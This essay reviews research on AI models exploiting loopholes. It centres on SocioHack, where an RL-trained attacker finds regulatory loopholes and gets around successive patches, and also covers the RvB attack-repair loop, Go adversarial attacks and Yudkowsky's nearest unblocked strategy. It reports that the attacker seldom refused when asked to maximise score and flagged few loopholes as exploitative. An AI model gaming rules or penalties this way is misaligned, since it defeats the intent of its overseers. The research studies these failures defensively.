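- *Historical* (32 settings). These come from real regulations in which people found loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the amendments from the text and kept them as an answer key.
- *Synthetic* (20 settings). A language model wrote these around planted loopholes, and people checked them.
- *Fictional* (20 settings). These move the synthetic settings to invented worlds, where knowledge of real institutions should not help.

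The attacker is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the consequences and writes the patches. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, and writes six plans. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes.
2. The simulator translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a hidden description of the setting, and calculates a score.
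3. Reinforcement learning makes plans like the better ones more likely.
4. For every loophole that a plan used successfully, the simulator model writes a patch, which goes into the next prompt.

The reward for a plan is

R = η + q if η > 0, and R = 0 otherwise

Here η is 0 if the plan violates a patch or is malformed, ½ if it complies but does not beat the best score so far, and 1 if it complies and beats that score. The number q, between 0 and 1, depends on how the plan's score ranks within its group of six. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward. If the average is 1.0, for example, a plan with a reward of 1.8 counts as +0.8, and one that violates a patch counts as −1.0.

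This reward encourages the attacker to comply with the regulation's text and keep beating its own record. It does not measure whether a plan serves the regulation's purpose.

### What the training added

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Each method could generate 60 plans per setting. "Best of N" generates all of them at once, without access to any patches. Iterative prompting adds the growing list of patches to the prompt. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans.

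Recall here is the average share of amendments in the answer key that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of discovered strategies that matched an amendment. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
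| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical settings, with recall 7.5 percentage points above the best alternative, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes. The model may also have read about these loopholes, since the settings come from publicly documented cases.

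The other two groups were meant to test whether the behaviour extends beyond such cases, and reinforcement learning did not come first in either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which leave little else to discover once a method has found them. The same pattern could appear if reinforcement learning's advantage elsewhere came partly from memory. But a model trained only on the historical settings scored over 15 points higher on both other groups than models trained on those groups directly, which suggests that the training also taught a transferable skill.

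Precision and novelty are hard to interpret separately. A strategy that matches no amendment lowers precision but counts as novel, and it may be either a new loophole or a plan that would not work. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers classified 12.8% of the historical strategies as novel.

Ordinary safeguards had little effect. The model often refused when told outright to hack the system, but almost never when asked to earn a high score. When it reviewed the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Making the penalties in the scoring criteria 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but left recall almost unchanged. Four other open models, trained the same way, recovered 46% to 52% of the historical amendments.

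### A hundred rounds of patches

The main experiment lasted ten rounds. Liu and colleagues extended it to 100 rounds in five of the historical settings:

| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
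| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing through all 100 rounds. Many patches had banned only the visible form of a loophole, and later plans often kept the mechanism and adapted the form to the patches' wording. The researchers conclude that patching does not converge to a stable rule set and pushes the search towards subtler loopholes.

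The patches look better when judged by the scores, which peaked early in most settings and then declined. The remaining loopholes were therefore generally less rewarding. The paper does not define "pass rate", but if it means the share of plans that comply with the patches, the patches blocked every plan in the last round in four settings. They may also have blocked legitimate plans. The study counts loopholes but does not report how much honest conduct the patches forbid, so readers cannot tell a well-repaired regulation from one that forbids nearly everything.

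The defender was also fairly weak. It wrote a patch for each loophole and, unlike the people who repaired ISO/IEC 9798, did not reorganize the rules or look for a common cause. The result is good evidence against patching one loophole at a time, but weaker evidence about more careful repair.

### How far to trust the simulation

Gemini 3 Flash simulates the consequences, writes the patches and judges whether a plan matches a historical amendment. A misinterpretation of a regulation could therefore affect all three steps. Liu and colleagues checked parts of this process against human judgment.

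The judge agreed with the final human label on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments. The first two annotators had agreed with each other on only 83, and a third settled the rest. The judge missed some matches and reported some false ones. For instance, it sometimes counted a plan as a match when the plan merely did what the amendment required.

In another check, annotators accepted 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. Acceptance was lower for the plans that matter most, those in which the simulator had recorded at least one action. Both annotators accepted its reading of 34 of these 46 plans.

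The attacker might also have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead of the regulations. To test this, the researchers asked the attacker's model which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, and much of that came from picking whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the loopholes are not just a product of the simulator, but the evidence is weak because reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit a quirk that it can't predict when asked.

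None of these checks shows that a real agency, court or competitor would react as assumed in the hidden description. The paper presents its results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

### RvB: repairs that held for five rounds

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more success with a loop for repairing software. In *RvB*, one language-model agent attacked a pharmacy management application that had ten selected vulnerabilities, while another repaired it. Neither agent's parameters change and both start afresh in each round, so only the software, with its earlier patches, carries over.

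In each round, the attacker probes the application and writes a report, the defender investigates and edits the code, and a final test checks whether the weakness is gone. The defence succeeded in 80% of cases by the third round and 90% by the fifth, which was the maximum. Over the same rounds, the number of successful attacks the attacker had discovered rose from five to seven.

An attack can also fail because the patch has broken the application, so Huang and colleagues separately counted the repairs that stopped the attack and left the service running. Their loop caused no disruption in any round. A comparison system, whose agents cooperated instead of opposing each other, disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. The researchers credit the attacker's precise reports, which helped the defender avoid indiscriminate changes. SocioHack has no comparable test of its patches.

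In a second experiment, the defender revised the rules of a filter that protects a chatbot from manipulation. The defence succeeded only 45% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

The 90% success rate represents nine of ten vulnerabilities, all in one application, and was measured on attacks that the loop itself produced. The Go defender did just as well by that standard, beating the attackers it had trained against more than 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that their repairs generalize to unseen attacks, but they did not train an attacker against the finished system, and the Go defender failed that test.

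### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that we should expect repeated patching of an AI's goals to fail. In round i, the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and the best option it can find is Xᵢ, which its designers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ meant to exclude this kind of behaviour, giving new preferences Uᵢ₊₁. The AI's next choice, Xᵢ₊₁, is then likely to be very similar to Xᵢ, changed just enough to avoid the penalty, because whatever made Xᵢ attractive usually makes similar options attractive too.

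Suppose a company rewards its support staff for each request they close. Splitting one request into two earns 100 points a day, reopening solved requests and closing them again earns 98, and honest work earns 60. If the company bans splitting, reopening becomes the highest-scoring option.

Arbital gives three preconditions:

- The AI chooses options by their consequences, or searches in some other way that would lead it to a similar option for the same reason.
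- The domain is so rich that nobody can describe all the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses one can list them all.
- The designers cannot give the AI an exact criterion for a good outcome. A chess program has one, so its designers don't need endless patches to define good play.

The argument also depends on the AI gaining new options. A penalty can lower the value of an option but never raise it, so

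Uᵢ₊₁(X) ≤ Uᵢ(X) for every option X

and the best attainable value cannot rise while the set of options stays the same. In Arbital's example, the AI becomes more capable after each patch and thinks of something new. The SocioHack settings had a fixed list of actions, and the decline in scores there fits this inequality. The best score came late in two of the settings, which is possible because a model in training does not find its best option at once.

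The Go results are better evidence that a patch leaves some attack open than that the next attack will be the one nearest to the blocked attack. Most of the new attacks were cyclic, like the one the repair had blocked. This is partly because many of the attackers started from an earlier cyclic one, but the fresh attacker, which did not, also found a cyclic attack. The gift attack, however, was quite different from anything the developers had blocked.

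Go also shows that an exact criterion may not be enough. Everyone agrees on who has won a finished game, but KataGo had to learn from examples which positions lead to a win, and training on examples of cyclic attacks did not teach it to recognize the next variation.

One penalty in the Go experiments did work. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that 59% of its games reached the limit of 900 moves. They feared that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game had stopped early. Counting games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share to 22%, and then penalising them more than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero. A program can check exactly whether a game has reached the limit, so the attacker had no similar tactic that would bring the same benefit without the penalty.

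### Learning from the patches

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on. The post suggests letting the robot infer from the first few bans that it should not break vases at all, but leaves open whether an AI could infer less obvious restrictions in the same way.

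Adversarial training in Go relies on this kind of inference, which the network failed to make. To a human, the cyclic attacks are minor variations on one idea, with the same simple defence. The network learned to resist each variation it had seen without learning the idea. This evidence comes from networks trained by self-play. A language model that can read the reason for a ban might generalize better, but SocioHack does not test that, because its model was rewarded for getting around the patches.

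A comment on the same post describes a much older case, in which Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game. It found that warships could serve as fuel tenders, waiting in the rear and trading places with damaged ships at the front. The rules allowed this, but hardly anyone had done it. From 1982, the organizers made the exchange slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a fleet stay agile by sinking its own damaged ships.

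Arbital concludes instead that designers should list what the AI may do rather than what it may not. An access policy that refuses every request without a matching rule already works this way, but it also refuses harmless requests that nobody foresaw. A reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul replied that reasonable designers would not build an AI that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because the approach is so clearly unworkable. Yudkowsky answered that advanced systems would probably maximize something over a rich set of options anyway. Regulators have less choice than AI designers, since people and companies pursue their own goals whatever the rules are.

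### Loopholes as an audit

Liu and colleagues also suggest that drafters could use an attacker model to search a regulation for loopholes before it takes effect, then close those that matter. Each real loophole it finds is useful to them, even if the search is incomplete and the cycle of search and repair never ends.

They support this with a run on the rules for drug patents. The first patch resembled a reform the United States enacted in 2003, the next ones resembled a 2013 court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. But this is a single setting, and the model could have read about the reforms and the debate over the bills.

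This use is consistent with the argument about unblocked strategies, which implies that the repaired regulation will still have loopholes and that the search may not find them. On average, the search missed 39% of the historical amendments, although people had already discovered the loopholes behind them. The 90.85% precision also depends on having an answer key, which a new regulation lacks. Liu and colleagues say that experts must check every proposed loophole before anyone acts on it.

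Once a regulation is public, anyone else can run the same search. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark responded to SocioHack by predicting an "institutional DDoS", a term borrowed from attacks that overwhelm a website with automated requests. SocioHack tested no real institutions, so this remains a forecast. But its simulated regulator could patch its rules after every round, while the two reforms of the drug patent rules came ten years apart. A loophole found after publication may therefore stay open for years, while drafters can fix one found earlier by rewriting the text.
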